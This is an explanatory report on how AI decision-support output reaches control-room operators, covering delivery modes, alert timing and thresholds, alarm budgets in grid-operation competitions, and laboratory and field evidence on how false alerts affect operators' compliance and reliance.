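# How and When AI Advice Reaches Control-Room Operators

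## Control-room work and how machine advice reaches it

A control room is a workplace where a small staff uses screens, telephones and radio to monitor and control a large technical system, such as a power grid, a railway, a stretch of airspace or a chemical plant. For decades the computers in these rooms have collected measurements and sounded alarms. Newer software, such as the tools described in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025), also monitors conditions, diagnoses anomalies, anticipates developments and recommends actions. Whether this output helps depends on its quality, whether it comes unasked, when it arrives and what form it takes.

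Adoption is at an early stage. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes real-time recommendations for operators as a possible use of machine learning. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found utilities using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but uneven or unauditable output held back wider use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) counts GridOptions, which offers grid operators alternative plans for relieving congestion, among the first AI decision-support tools in any grid control room. There is also little evidence from users. Of the 25 control-room studies that Mancuso and colleagues examined closely, 11 included a user-centred assessment, and only two concerned railways.

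### What operators do

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes the operator's job from the viewpoint of engineers at RTE, the French transmission company. Operators manage the flows on power lines, take equipment out of service for planned maintenance and prevent blackouts. When they suspect a problem, they mostly look for a remedy by hand and test it in a simulator. They can reconnect lines so that power takes another route, change what power stations produce, draw on batteries or trim consumption by a few percent. Switching a line is quick, but starting up a power station can take hours. Marot and colleagues argue that operators cannot keep watching everything on dozens of screens as grids grow more complex. They are making the case for an assistant and do not measure the overload, but incident records show what it can look like.

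On 4 July 2025 Czech dispatchers had about eight minutes to deal with an overloaded line before part of the grid collapsed. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025), from the association of European transmission companies, gives the sequence. At 11:51:08 a 400 kV line disconnected after a cable broke, and within a minute a smaller line, V208, was carrying 126% of its limit. The dispatchers could not work out which power stations had lost output, because some plants sent no live data to their control system and one large unit still showed a closed circuit breaker although it was producing nothing. Meanwhile they searched for a switching remedy but found no effective one. They also used the simulator to test redispatch, which means ordering power stations to change their output, but judged it too slow. A power station telephoned at 11:52:51, and at 11:58:25 an operator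 rang the power-plant owner's technical centre to ask about two units. At 11:59:44 an operator switched off V208 to prevent permanent damage to it. Seconds later the area separated from the grid and collapsed, with the loss of 28% of Czech consumption. Over the next seven minutes a nuclear plant and two other plant operators telephoned to ask what was happening.

Those eight minutes included monitoring, diagnosis, planning, coordination and action, nearly all of it overlapping. They also illustrate situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Mancuso and colleagues repeat the usual definition, which is perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding them and projecting how they will develop. The Czech dispatchers could perceive the overload but could not establish its cause.

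### Alarms, predictions and recommendations

A conventional alarm goes off when a measured value crosses a limit. It shows only that one fact about the present, and the operator has to work out what it means, which can be hard. Before the European grid disturbance of 4 November 2006, two German companies, E.ON Netz and RWE TSO, shared a line with different settings at each end. According to the *Final Report* by UCTE, then the association of continental grid companies, RWE's alarm was set to go off at 1,795 amperes and its protection equipment to cut the line at 2,100. At E.ON's end the cut-off was 3,000. E.ON said its dispatchers did not know RWE's settings, but RWE said it had supplied them. A dispatcher who had the wrong cut-off in mind would think the same current was far less urgent.

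A prediction concerns a value the system has not yet reached, so it rests on assumptions. Grid companies continually calculate what would happen if any single element failed. ENTSO-E records that, just before the Czech incident, this calculation put V208 at 98.2% of its limit if the 400 kV line were to fail. The line did fail, and V208 rose to 126%. The expert panel's conclusions in ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) point to an unexpected fall in generation after the failure. The calculation had covered only the loss of the line.

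A recommendation is a specific action that the system proposes and the operator may accept, change or reject. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes software that its developers first trained to run a grid autonomously and then turned into an assistant. The assistant proposes actions in under three seconds, projects the effect of each, and changes nothing on the live grid until the operator confirms. One screen can show all three kinds of output. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group of participants had an alarm list beside a panel that gave the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded, along with a short version of the procedure to follow.

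From here on, "alert" means any pushed signal that something needs attention, with or without a recommended action. It may come from a measurement or a forecast. A false alert concerns an event that would not have happened even if no one had acted. A nuisance alert is correct but useless, for example because the operator is already dealing with the problem. False alerts are hard to count when they come from forecasts. If an operator acts on a predicted overload and no overload follows, the log alone doesn't show whether the action prevented it or the forecast was wrong.

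### Push, pull, standing display and hybrids

In push delivery, the system determines when its output appears. The trigger is the condition that makes it offer support, such as a forecast that loading will exceed 100% within the next half hour. In pull delivery, output appears only when the operator asks for it, by pressing a button or typing a question to a language-model assistant. A standing display is always visible and updates automatically, but does not alert the operator. Many real designs are hybrids, and the most common one pushes a small symbol that the operator opens to see the content.

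Suppose a grid operator at 14:00 is halfway through a planned switching job, taking a line out of service step by step with a field crew on the telephone. The AI tool forecasts that a different line may overload at 14:20. The operator could relieve that line by reconnecting lines at a substation, which takes five minutes, or by redispatch, which takes fifteen.

| Delivery | What appears at 14:00 | How the operator gets to the forecast |
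|---|---|---|
| Push | A sound, and a window over the switching plan: the line's name, its expected loading, 20 minutes remaining, a suggested reconnection | Reads or dismisses the window before going on |
| Pull | Nothing | Opens the tool and requests a forecast |
| Standing display | In a list at the edge of the screen, the line's expected loading changes from 94% to 106% | Happens to look at the list |
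| Hybrid | A small symbol beside the line on the grid map | Notices the symbol, then opens it when ready |

The push window is the hardest to miss, but it interrupts a job in which a skipped step could endanger the crew. Pull doesn't interrupt, but an operator absorbed in switching has little reason to ask about another line. The standing display works only if the operator glances at it at the right moment. With the hybrid, the system pushes an alert, and the operator chooses when to pull up the recommendation. The risk is that the operator sees the symbol, means to open it after the next step, and forgets.

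Marot and colleagues propose organising the operator's screen around tasks instead of alarms. Each task would describe the problem and the background needed to understand it, give its priority and the time left, and list the available actions with their expected effectiveness. Operators could add their own tasks and reorder the list, partly to correct any bias the automatic ranking introduces.

### Three meanings of timing

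People call advice early or late in three senses, and it can be early in one and late in another.

One sense is lead time, the time between the output's arrival and the last moment when acting on it still helps. Lead time therefore depends on the remedy as well as the forecast. In the scenario, a window at 14:00 leaves 15 minutes for the substation and 5 for redispatch. If the operator of a pull system first asks at 14:08, it is too late for redispatch and 7 minutes remain for the substation.

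The 2006 disturbance developed on a similar timescale. E.ON had switched off a double line at 21:38 so that a shipyard could move a ship down the river Ems, and the flow on the line it shared with RWE rose sharply. UCTE reports that until 22:07 E.ON assumed it had no immediate need for redispatch. After 22:07 redispatch would have taken too long. The flow therefore crossed RWE's warning value only when it was almost or already too late for redispatch. At 22:10 E.ON tried switching, a faster remedy, without calculating its effect. The line cut out, other lines followed, and the continental grid split into three.

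However, forecasts made further ahead are usually less certain. Marot and colleagues give the example of an operator who, at 7:00, has one incident forecast for about 8:30 and another for about 9:00. The first has only one preventive remedy, and the operator has only a couple of minutes to choose it. For the second, waiting until the 8:00 simulation might show that the problem has gone away.

Timing can also be judged relative to the operator's other work. At 14:00 the operator is partway through a step with the crew, but there may be a pause at 14:02. Waiting those two minutes would hardly affect the overload but may matter a good deal to the switching job. Interruption cost means the time an operator loses, the errors they make and the work they lose track of because of an alert. Marot and colleagues advise that an assistant should consider the operator's current task and mental availability,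 and start fewer, shorter exchanges in tense periods. They had not tested this design guidance.

The remaining sense of timing is whether advice arrives before or after the operator has formed a judgement. If the suggested reconnection arrives before the operator has looked at the threatened line, it becomes the starting point, and people tend to give undue weight to the first piece of information they see. If it arrives after the operator has settled on redispatch, it serves as a second opinion, which the operator may use or dismiss. Holding advice back until the operator has a view takes time, which reduces the lead time in the scenario.

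### Following advice and being right to follow it

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means leaving things unchecked while the system is silent. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. A pilot complies by acting when the warning comes on, and relies on it by never checking for ice while it stays off. A pilot can do one without the other. For example, a pilot tired of false warnings may ignore the light when it comes on but still assume there is no ice when it is off.

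Acceptance means carrying out a recommendation, whether or not it is right. Recent research on AI advice often uses "reliance" for this as well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out the related terms "over-reliance", for accepting wrong advice, and "under-reliance", for rejecting right advice. Automation bias is following wrong machine advice, or missing a problem the machine did not report, because the operator did not check. An operator who tests a bad recommendation in a simulator with the same faulty data, and then follows it, has made a different kind of mistake, because they did check.

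| | Operator follows the advice | Operator does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Justified acceptance | Under-reliance: the operator loses a useful action |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance, and automation bias if the operator failed to check | Justified rejection |

An acceptance rate counts every accepted recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Suppose two control rooms each receive 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and each accept 90. Staff in the first room accept all the right ones and reject all the wrong ones. Staff in the second accept 80 right ones and all 10 wrong ones, and reject the other 10 right ones. Both rooms have a 90% acceptance rate, but the second has made 20 errors and the first has made none.

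Acceptance also overstates influence, because an operator who was about to reconnect the substation anyway will "accept" a recommendation to do so. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this point about agreement in general, and describes measures that avoid the problem by recording a person's first answer before showing the advice. Switch fraction measures how often people then change to the machine's answer, and weight of advice measures how far they move towards it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also distinguishes people who begin wrong and receive right advice, who should switch, from people who begin right and receive wrong advice, who should keep their answer. Working control rooms seldom record what the operator would have done without advice, so these measures mostly need an experiment.

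*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) adds a middle row to the grid for advice about as good as the person's own answer, where following it does no particular harm or good. Under pull delivery, the operator in the scenario may never open the tool. The forecast then falls in no cell of the grid, and the acceptance rate stays as high as before even though the line overloads.

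Even sorting the rows can be hard. At 22:10 on that night in 2006, E.ON's dispatchers joined two busbars, the conductors that link lines inside a substation, expecting the current on the threatened line to fall by about 80 amperes. UCTE later established by simulation that it had risen by 67 amperes. If a machine had recommended the same step, the control-room log would have recorded only that the dispatchers accepted the recommendation.

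## How a system decides whether and when to alert

Most alerting software compares an estimate of danger with a threshold. Its designers have to choose how probable an event must be before the software alerts the operator, and how long the software should wait for a better forecast when the current one is doubtful. Both choices depend on how often the event happens, because even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when events are rare.

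### How many alerts are true

The base rate, p, is the share of checks in which the event really is on its way. The hit rate, h, is the share of those cases in which the system alerts, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless cases in which it alerts anyway. True alerts therefore occur in ph of all checks and false alerts in (1 − p)f, so the share of alerts that are true is

ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

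Suppose a system checks a grid 10,000 times, and an overload is coming in 100 of those checks (p = 0.01). The system alerts in 95 of the 100 (h = 0.95) and in 495 of the 9,900 harmless checks (f = 0.05). Operators receive 590 alerts, of which about 16% are true. If overloads are ten times rarer (p = 0.001), the same system produces about 10 true alerts and 500 false ones, so only about 2% are true.

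At p = 0.01, raising the hit rate to 100% would increase the share of alerts that are true only from 16% to 17%, whereas cutting the false-alert rate f from 5% to 1% would increase it to about half. Silence is very informative, since the system misses an overload in only 5 of the 9,410 checks in which it stays silent. An operator therefore has good grounds to rely on the system's silence but rather weak grounds to comply with its alerts, even before considering how a run of false alerts may change the operator's behaviour.

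### Why earlier alerts are less accurate

Air traffic control shows how accuracy falls as a forecast reaches further ahead. A conflict occurs when two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, commonly 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Software predicts conflicts by projecting each aircraft's path over a look-ahead time, and small errors grow as that time increases. If the software has the heading of a 480-knot aircraft wrong by one degree, the predicted position is off by about 0.3 nautical miles after 2 minutes and 2.8 after 20, more than half the required horizontal separation.

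Bilimoria, Paglione and Lee, in *Performance Analysis of a Conflict Probe Utilizing Only State Vector Information*, measured the effect on almost eight hours of traffic recorded over Indianapolis in May 1999. Recordings contain few conflicts because controllers prevent them, so the researchers shifted the aircraft tracks in time until the data contained 546. They ran a simple detector that projected each aircraft straight ahead from its current position and velocity. The rates of missed and false alerts both rose steeply as the look-ahead time went from zero to 5 minutes, and then climbed slowly towards 100%. Their "false alert rate" is the share of alerts that are false, which differs from f above. The grid detector in the example has an f of 5% but a false alert rate of 84% by their definition.

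This detector had no flight-plan data, and more than half of the aircraft pairs changed route or altitude shortly before the conflict. That explains much of the error at short range, where a detector with flight plans would do better. At longer range, flight plans would have helped less because errors in the position and velocity data mattered more.

Uncertainty produces misses and false alerts at the same time, and a formula used by Xia, Verdonk Gallego and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Predictor and Conflict Detection Figures of Merit*, makes it clear why. Their detector predicts the time gap between two aircraft at the point where their routes cross. If the predicted gap is μ, the prediction error has standard deviation σ and the minimum safe gap is T, the probability of a conflict is

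P = Φ((T − μ)/σ) − Φ((−T − μ)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Take a minimum gap of 60 seconds, one pair of aircraft with a predicted gap of 30 seconds, and another with a predicted gap of 120. Shortly before the crossing, σ might be 20 seconds, which gives the pairs conflict probabilities of 93% and 0.1%. Any sensible threshold separates them. Much earlier, σ might be 90 seconds, and the probabilities become 47% and 23%. A threshold of 50% now misses the dangerous pair, and one of 20% produces an alert for both. Xia and colleagues therefore made the detector's time and probability thresholds adjustable, so that its users can tune them for each look-ahead time.

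Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025) calculated in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* that, for small uncrewed aircraft, the chance of detecting a conflict is below 50% when the time to the conflict equals the look-ahead time. The software repeats the check as the aircraft converge, so it may still detect a conflict it missed at first, but with less time left to act.

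Repeated checks can also filter out false alerts, but they delay real ones. The Indianapolis detector issued an alert only after three consecutive predictions, made 12 seconds apart, agreed, which took at least 24 seconds. That delay hardly matters when the system looks 20 minutes ahead, but it would matter a great deal for the conflict alert that controllers use around US airports, which looks only 40 seconds ahead. *Getting the Timing Right on CAs*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes an eight-week simulation with controllers to study an even shorter look-ahead time. A preliminary field study in 2018 had suggested that 30 or 35 seconds might reduce nuisance alerts without making flying less safe.

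### Where the time goes

In the line-overload scenario, the forecast appears at 14:00 and the overload is due at 14:20. The table gives invented but plausible times for each stage of the response.

| Stage | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The software collects measurements and runs the forecast | Finished at 14:00 |
| Notice | The operator looks up from the switching job | 0.5 |
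| Read or hear | The operator takes in the line, the loading and the suggested remedy | 0.5 |
| Decide | The operator tests the remedy in the simulator | 2 |
| Coordinate | The operator telephones the field crew or a power station | 1.5 |
| Act | Reconnection at the substation, or redispatch | 5 or 15 |

Lead time has to cover the stages from noticing to coordinating, which take four and a half minutes here, and redispatch leaves five minutes for them. If the forecast had taken one minute longer to compute, redispatch would have been impossible, even though the screen would still have shown 19 minutes to the overload.

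Coordination alone can take all the time available after an alert. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes an alarm for aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways in poor visibility. If one aircraft strays towards the other's path, the controller may have less than 10 seconds to order the other pilot to abandon the landing. In simulations, some pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond, even when the controller used the word "immediately". They weren't expecting such an order so late in the approach.

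When there are only seconds to act, the length of the message matters too. In *Timing the Message*, Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025) modelled spoken notifications for drivers and pilots, counting time in words of about 0.3 seconds each. Conveyance time is how long the whole message takes, and comprehension time is how long it takes until the listener knows what to do. A reaction delay follows, and then a follow-through time during which the listener continues the action. One of their examples, "Shift right, car merging from the left side", takes eight words, or 2.4 seconds, but the driver knows what to do after two words. With a reaction delay of another two word-lengths, the driver starts to move after 1.2 seconds. If the instruction came at the end, the driver would start after 3 seconds.

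Hsu and colleagues trained several versions of the notifying software by trial and error and tested them in a spacecraft-landing game and a highway simulation. A version that assumed instant delivery and reaction succeeded in 22% of landings and 28% of drives. Allowing for speaking time raised these rates to 94% and 87%, and also allowing for reaction time raised them to 97% and 93%. The driving gain from 87% to 93% is uncertain because results for the version that allowed only for speaking time varied by 11 points either way.

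The software failed when listeners reacted slowly. After training on reaction delays of around two word-lengths, it succeeded in at least 96% of landings when the delay was two or less, but in none when it was three. Even a version trained for a delay of three succeeded in only 11%. All the listeners were simulated, and a language model estimated how much they understood after each word, so nobody yet knows how large the gains would be with people. Stating the action before the reason is an easy precaution in any case.

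### When an alert is worth the interruption

Whether to push an alert depends on what the operator can still prevent and what the interruption does to other work. If P is the probability of the event given the evidence so far, L the loss that an alert now would avert, and C the interruption cost, the basic rule is to push when

P × L > C

or, put differently, when P exceeds C/L. With L at 100 and C at 12, in any common unit, the threshold is 12%. For a detector whose output is only yes or no, P is simply the share of its alerts that are true. The detector in the earlier example therefore passes at a base rate of 1%, where 16% of its alerts are true, and fails at 0.1%, where 2% are. An alert that is usually false can still be worth sending.

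This rule ignores the option of waiting. In the overload scenario, suppose P is 0.10 at 14:00. By 14:08, a new forecast will either raise P to 0.35 or rule the overload out. By 14:15, a later forecast will either raise P to 0.60 or rule the overload out. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the possible values of P at each time, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0.10. The chance that P rises to 0.35 by 14:08 is therefore 0.10/0.35, or about 0.29, and the chance that it rises to 0.60 by 14:15 is 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17.

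The operator has fewer remedies as time passes. At 14:00 the operator can use either redispatch or reconnection, and an alert averts a loss of 100. At 14:08 only reconnection is left, and an alert averts a loss of 80. At 14:15 the operator can only draw on batteries or trim consumption, and an alert averts a loss of 40. Interrupting the operator causes a loss of 12 at all three times.

| Time of alert | Time to overload | Chance that the system alerts | Expected loss averted | Expected interruption cost | Net value |
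|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 20 minutes | 1 | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 12 | −2 |
| 14:08 | 12 minutes | 0.29 | 0.10 × 80 = 8 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 14:15 | 5 minutes | 0.17 | 0.10 × 40 = 4 | 2 | 2 |

The middle moment, 14:08, is best because waiting until then avoids about seven in ten interruptions and loses a fifth of the benefit. Waiting until 14:15 avoids a few more interruptions but loses half of the remaining benefit.

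If the interruption penalty is below about 2.8, the system should alert at 14:00. Between 2.8 and 10, the basic rule gives the wrong answer because it checks only whether the net value of alerting now is positive. At a penalty of 5, for example, alerting at 14:00 passes that test with a net value of 5, but waiting until 14:08 has an expected net value of 6.6. The better rule is to alert now only if the net value is positive and higher than the expected net value of waiting.

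The cost also depends on the form of the alert and on what the operator is doing. A small symbol on the grid map might cost only 2, which would justify showing it at 14:00, provided the operator notices it and opens it in time. A full window might also cost only 2 if it appears during a pause in the switching job at 14:02. Even if redispatch is no longer an option by then and the loss averted is only 80, an alert in the pause is worth 0.10 × 80 − 2 = 6, more than the alert at 14:08.

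All this assumes that the operator would not have found the problem unaided and will act correctly once alerted. It also assumes that new forecasts use no resources and that acting on a false alert does no harm beyond the interruption. If reconnecting the substation weakens the grid somewhere else, the harm from a false alert is greater than 12 and the case for waiting is stronger.

### Choosing what to show at NASA

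The same reasoning can determine how much information to put on a screen. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) applied it to the displays used by engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion at NASA's Mission Control in Houston. If something looked wrong while an engine was firing, an engineer had to decide whether to let it burn, stop it or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing to fire a faulty engine could destroy the Shuttle, while stopping too soon could force it to ditch in the ocean. The standard screen was dense with numbers, and other screens showed trends that might reveal a faulty sensor.

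Horvitz and Barry's group had built Vista, a system that calculated the probabilities of different faults from the Shuttle's live data and ranked the possible actions. It went into service in 1993. For the display, they proposed calculating what each additional piece of data would do to the engineer's decision. Let E be the data already on the screen, e the extra data, A(E) the best action for someone who knows only E, and t(E) the time it takes to review E. Then

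net value of showing e = eu[A(E + e), t(E + e)] − eu[A(E), t(E)]

Here eu is the expected utility of taking an action after a given delay. To find it, the computer multiplies the utility of the outcome in each possible engine state by the probability of that state and adds the results. It uses probabilities based on all the data it has, including data the engineer has not seen.

It can be better to leave correct and relevant data off the screen, because reading them takes time. In an invented example, the full data put the chance of a propellant leak at 80% and of a sensor fault at 20%. The expected utility is 20 for continuing the burn, 68 for halting at once, and 48 for halting after a delay to read the trend data. An engineer who would otherwise continue the burn gains 48 − 20 = 28 from seeing the trend. An engineer who is about to halt anyway loses 68 − 48 = 20, because the trend would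 only confirm the decision and delay it.

The formula assumes an expert who always picks the best action for the data in view. For trainees, Horvitz and Barry replaced that single action with the probability that the person would take each possible action. To support this, expert trainers built a model of trainees' beliefs by removing the finer distinctions from the expert model. Horvitz and Barry found the simpler, expert-only formula more suitable for live operations, where only experts made the decisions, and a prototype used it to highlight critical data in colour. They report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but give no measurements of whether decisions improved. Their delay term covers only the decision at hand and leaves out other work that the engineer drops to read the screen, which is the main loss in the grid example.

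### A budget for alarms

A designer can also ration alerts instead of assigning a penalty to each one. The French grid company RTE has run competitions in which AI agents operate a simulated power network. For the 2021 edition, Marot, Donnot and colleagues required the agents to warn an imaginary operator when they were likely to fail (*Learning to run a power network with trust*, 2021). Each agent had an "attention budget" of at most three units. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget refilled at 1.5 units a day when the agent sent no alarms. An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in a row, but after that only about one every 16 hours.

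An alarm also had to come between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout to earn points, and it earned the most at 35 minutes. Marot and colleagues reasoned that an operator could not study the problem in less than 10 minutes, and that a warning more than an hour ahead was not selective enough. An alarm that named the wrong area, out of three, earned about two-thirds of the points. An agent that avoided a blackout got 100 points, and one that failed without a valid warning lost 200. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day.

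The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 simulated weeks and had a blackout in the other eight. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its blackouts and the runner-up before four. Most of the blackouts without a valid alarm came soon after the opponent had disconnected a major line, which left too little time to give one. The runner-up also raised alarms too readily, and its alarm budget was too low to raise another 10% of the time, against 1.5% for the winner. The winner looked for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, and raised an alarm only if it found none.

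Even the winner's alarms were mostly false. It sent 0.63 a day and kept the grid running for about 130 simulated days, so it sent roughly 80 alarms and foresaw five blackouts. The score penalised false alarms only through the budget.

A further test by Marot and colleagues shows why an assistant needs to predict its own failures. They gave two agents, one that never acted and one that was good at solving overloads, a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for the passive agent but only 10 for the capable one, because it wasted the budget on problems that the capable agent then solved. When the rule also simulated the loss of further lines, the numbers rose to 21 and 13.

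van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, list further editions of the competition in 2022 and 2023. One from 2023 changed the task. According to Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), written by the company whose agent won, agents had to raise an alert when they might be unable to handle a line failure in the next hour. The alerts settled the result. Artelys scored 61 for them and the runner-up 49, while the runner-up did slightly better at running the grid and much better at using renewable energy. The final totals were 64.96 and 64.11.

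The scoring penalized needless alerts. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, part of the simulation software, awards 2 points by default if an agent gave an alert before a line failure that led to a blackout, and deducts 10 if it did not. If the grid survives the failure, the agent loses 1 point for alerting and gains 1 for staying silent. For an agent that puts the probability of a blackout at q, the expected score is 2q − (1 − q) for an alert and −10q + (1 − q) for silence, so alerting is better whenever q is above 1/7, or about 14%.

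### How much the guesses matter

Someone has to supply numbers for all these rules. Designers can estimate hit rates and false alerts by replaying old data, as Bilimoria and colleagues did, but recordings don't show how much an interruption disrupts an operator's work or how severe a disaster would have been if it had happened. Horvitz and Barry looked to future psychological research to measure the burden of reviewing information. Marot and colleagues chose 35 minutes as the ideal warning time and said that later competitions might adjust it. Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy, in *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers*, colour a predicted conflict red above a probability of 90% and orange from 40%, and state that they assumed both figures. Ten air traffic experts, two of them controllers, rated the concept 8.2 out of 10, but that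 rating doesn't establish whether 90% is the right threshold for red.

A rough estimate of the interruption cost can be good enough. In the overload example, 14:08 remains the best time to alert for any interruption cost from about 2.8 to 28, so a designer who cannot tell whether the value is 6 or 20 would still choose the right time. Above 28, the system should never alert.

The loss is harder to estimate. Only the ratio of cost to loss affects the choice, so making every loss ten times larger has the same effect as cutting the interruption cost from 12 to 1.2, and the best moment to alert moves to 14:00. An error of that size is easy to make because an overload may end with one line switched off or with a regional collapse like the Czech one in 2025, and the forecast may not distinguish between them. If the designer enters the worst case, such as a loss of 10,000, the system will alert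 at any probability above 0.12% under the basic rule, and nearly every alert will be false.

The rule's other weakness is that it treats the burden of each alert as separate, although a hundred needless alerts in a shift may leave the operator less ready for the next one. An alarm budget takes account of this, because an alarm now may leave none for later. But someone still has to choose the budget, and Marot and colleagues did not derive theirs, 1.5 alarms a day, from observations of operators.

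Designers can make such guesses easier to judge by working out the trade-off that a threshold implies. RTE's default points imply that warning of one blackout is worth up to six needless alerts. A dispatcher can dispute that figure, and most would presumably accept far more than six to be warned of a real blackout. Designers can also test different settings on people, as the FAA did with its look-ahead times, and observe what controllers miss and how late they act.

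## How operators respond to false, needless and numerous alerts

What operators learn from an alert system's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance implies that false alerts should make operators slower to act when an alert sounds, while missed events should make them check more when the system is silent.

### Why the two effects should be separate

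Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, explain the reasoning with two probabilities. Compliance should depend only on the share of alerts that are true, and reliance only on the chance that nothing is wrong when the system is silent.

False alerts mostly affect how operators respond to alerts. If the false-alarm rate of the grid detector in the earlier example rose from 5% to 50%, the share of its alerts that are true would fall from 16% to 2%, but its silence would still be correct 99.9% of the time. A perfectly rational operator would start to doubt the alerts but would have no new reason to check the grid when the detector was silent.

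### What happens in the laboratory

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how 32 students responded to false alarms and missed failures. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They pressed a key whenever the gauge left its permitted range, which counted as a failure. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

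| Alarm | Seconds to respond to a failure when the alarm sounded | Accuracy in telling failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 (no alarm to respond to) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.37 | 2.61 |

Misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students reacted as fast as those with the perfect alarm. False alarms slowed students so much that they would have been better off with no alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge before pressing the key. Both results fit the prediction.

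The result for the joystick task does not fit. Students with the false-alarm-prone system tracked the ball badly even while the alarm was silent. That alarm never missed a failure, so they had no reason to look at the gauge during silence, but they seem to have looked anyway. False alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance. Eye tracking in simulated drone flights supports this. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues found in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* that frequent false alarms drew pilots' gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

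One possible reason is that people notice false alarms more than misses. A false alarm makes a noise and operators can spot it with a quick look at the gauge, whereas a miss may go unnoticed. Wiczorek and colleagues designed an experiment to remove this difference. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". They learned after every image whether they had been right, so they could recognise a wrong green cue as easily as a wrong red one. Students also did some blocks without cues, and the researchers measured compliance and reliance as the change from each student's behaviour in those blocks.

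Raising the accuracy of green cues from 75% to 95% did not change how students responded to red cues, but the accuracy of red cues did affect how students used green ones. Students relied on green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time, but gave them no weight when red cues were right only 75% of the time, even though 90% of the green cues were correct. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, report the same asymmetry in response times, but not in people's stated confidence.

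False alerts damage both kinds of trust, while misses mainly damage one. The cause is unsettled. The simple version of the visibility explanation fails, but people may still pay more attention to an alert than to its absence, or they may fear missing a threat so much that any error makes them check. In *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) still treated the choice between visibility and trust as open.

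People who doubt a system may still use it poorly. Wiczorek and colleagues' students combined the cues with their own judgement and scored lower than they would have by always following the cues. People can also rely on warnings too much. In Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding to worthless warnings until the end, and found them hardest to ignore when the warning was built into the display they were reading. In the gauge experiment, students overruled nearly all of the alarm's misses but went along with about a third of its false alarms.

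The effect of false alerts on an operator's other work is less clear. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a tracking task while monitoring for traffic conflicts. As false alerts increased, the students complied less and tracked better. Colcombe's dissertation instead reports worse tracking and poorer memory under false alarms. The difference may depend on whether people dismiss doubtful alerts, which frees time for other work, or investigate them.

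### Did US air traffic controllers stop listening?

Researchers can use radar and radio recordings to look for a "cry wolf" effect among air traffic controllers, in which frequent false alerts lead people to ignore true ones or delay acting on them. Controllers have years of experience, while students in a laboratory get a few hours at most and have no professional duty to respond.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US centres and classed 47% of the alerts as false. Centres with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses to true alerts or more losses of separation. Either of the first two would have suggested that controllers had learned to distrust the system. Controllers often acted before the alert.

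That is good evidence against a large effect, but five centres are few for such a comparison, and they may also have differed in traffic and staffing. The measure of a response is also weak, because Wickens and colleagues looked for a change in an aircraft's path, and controllers often respond to a conflict without changing one.

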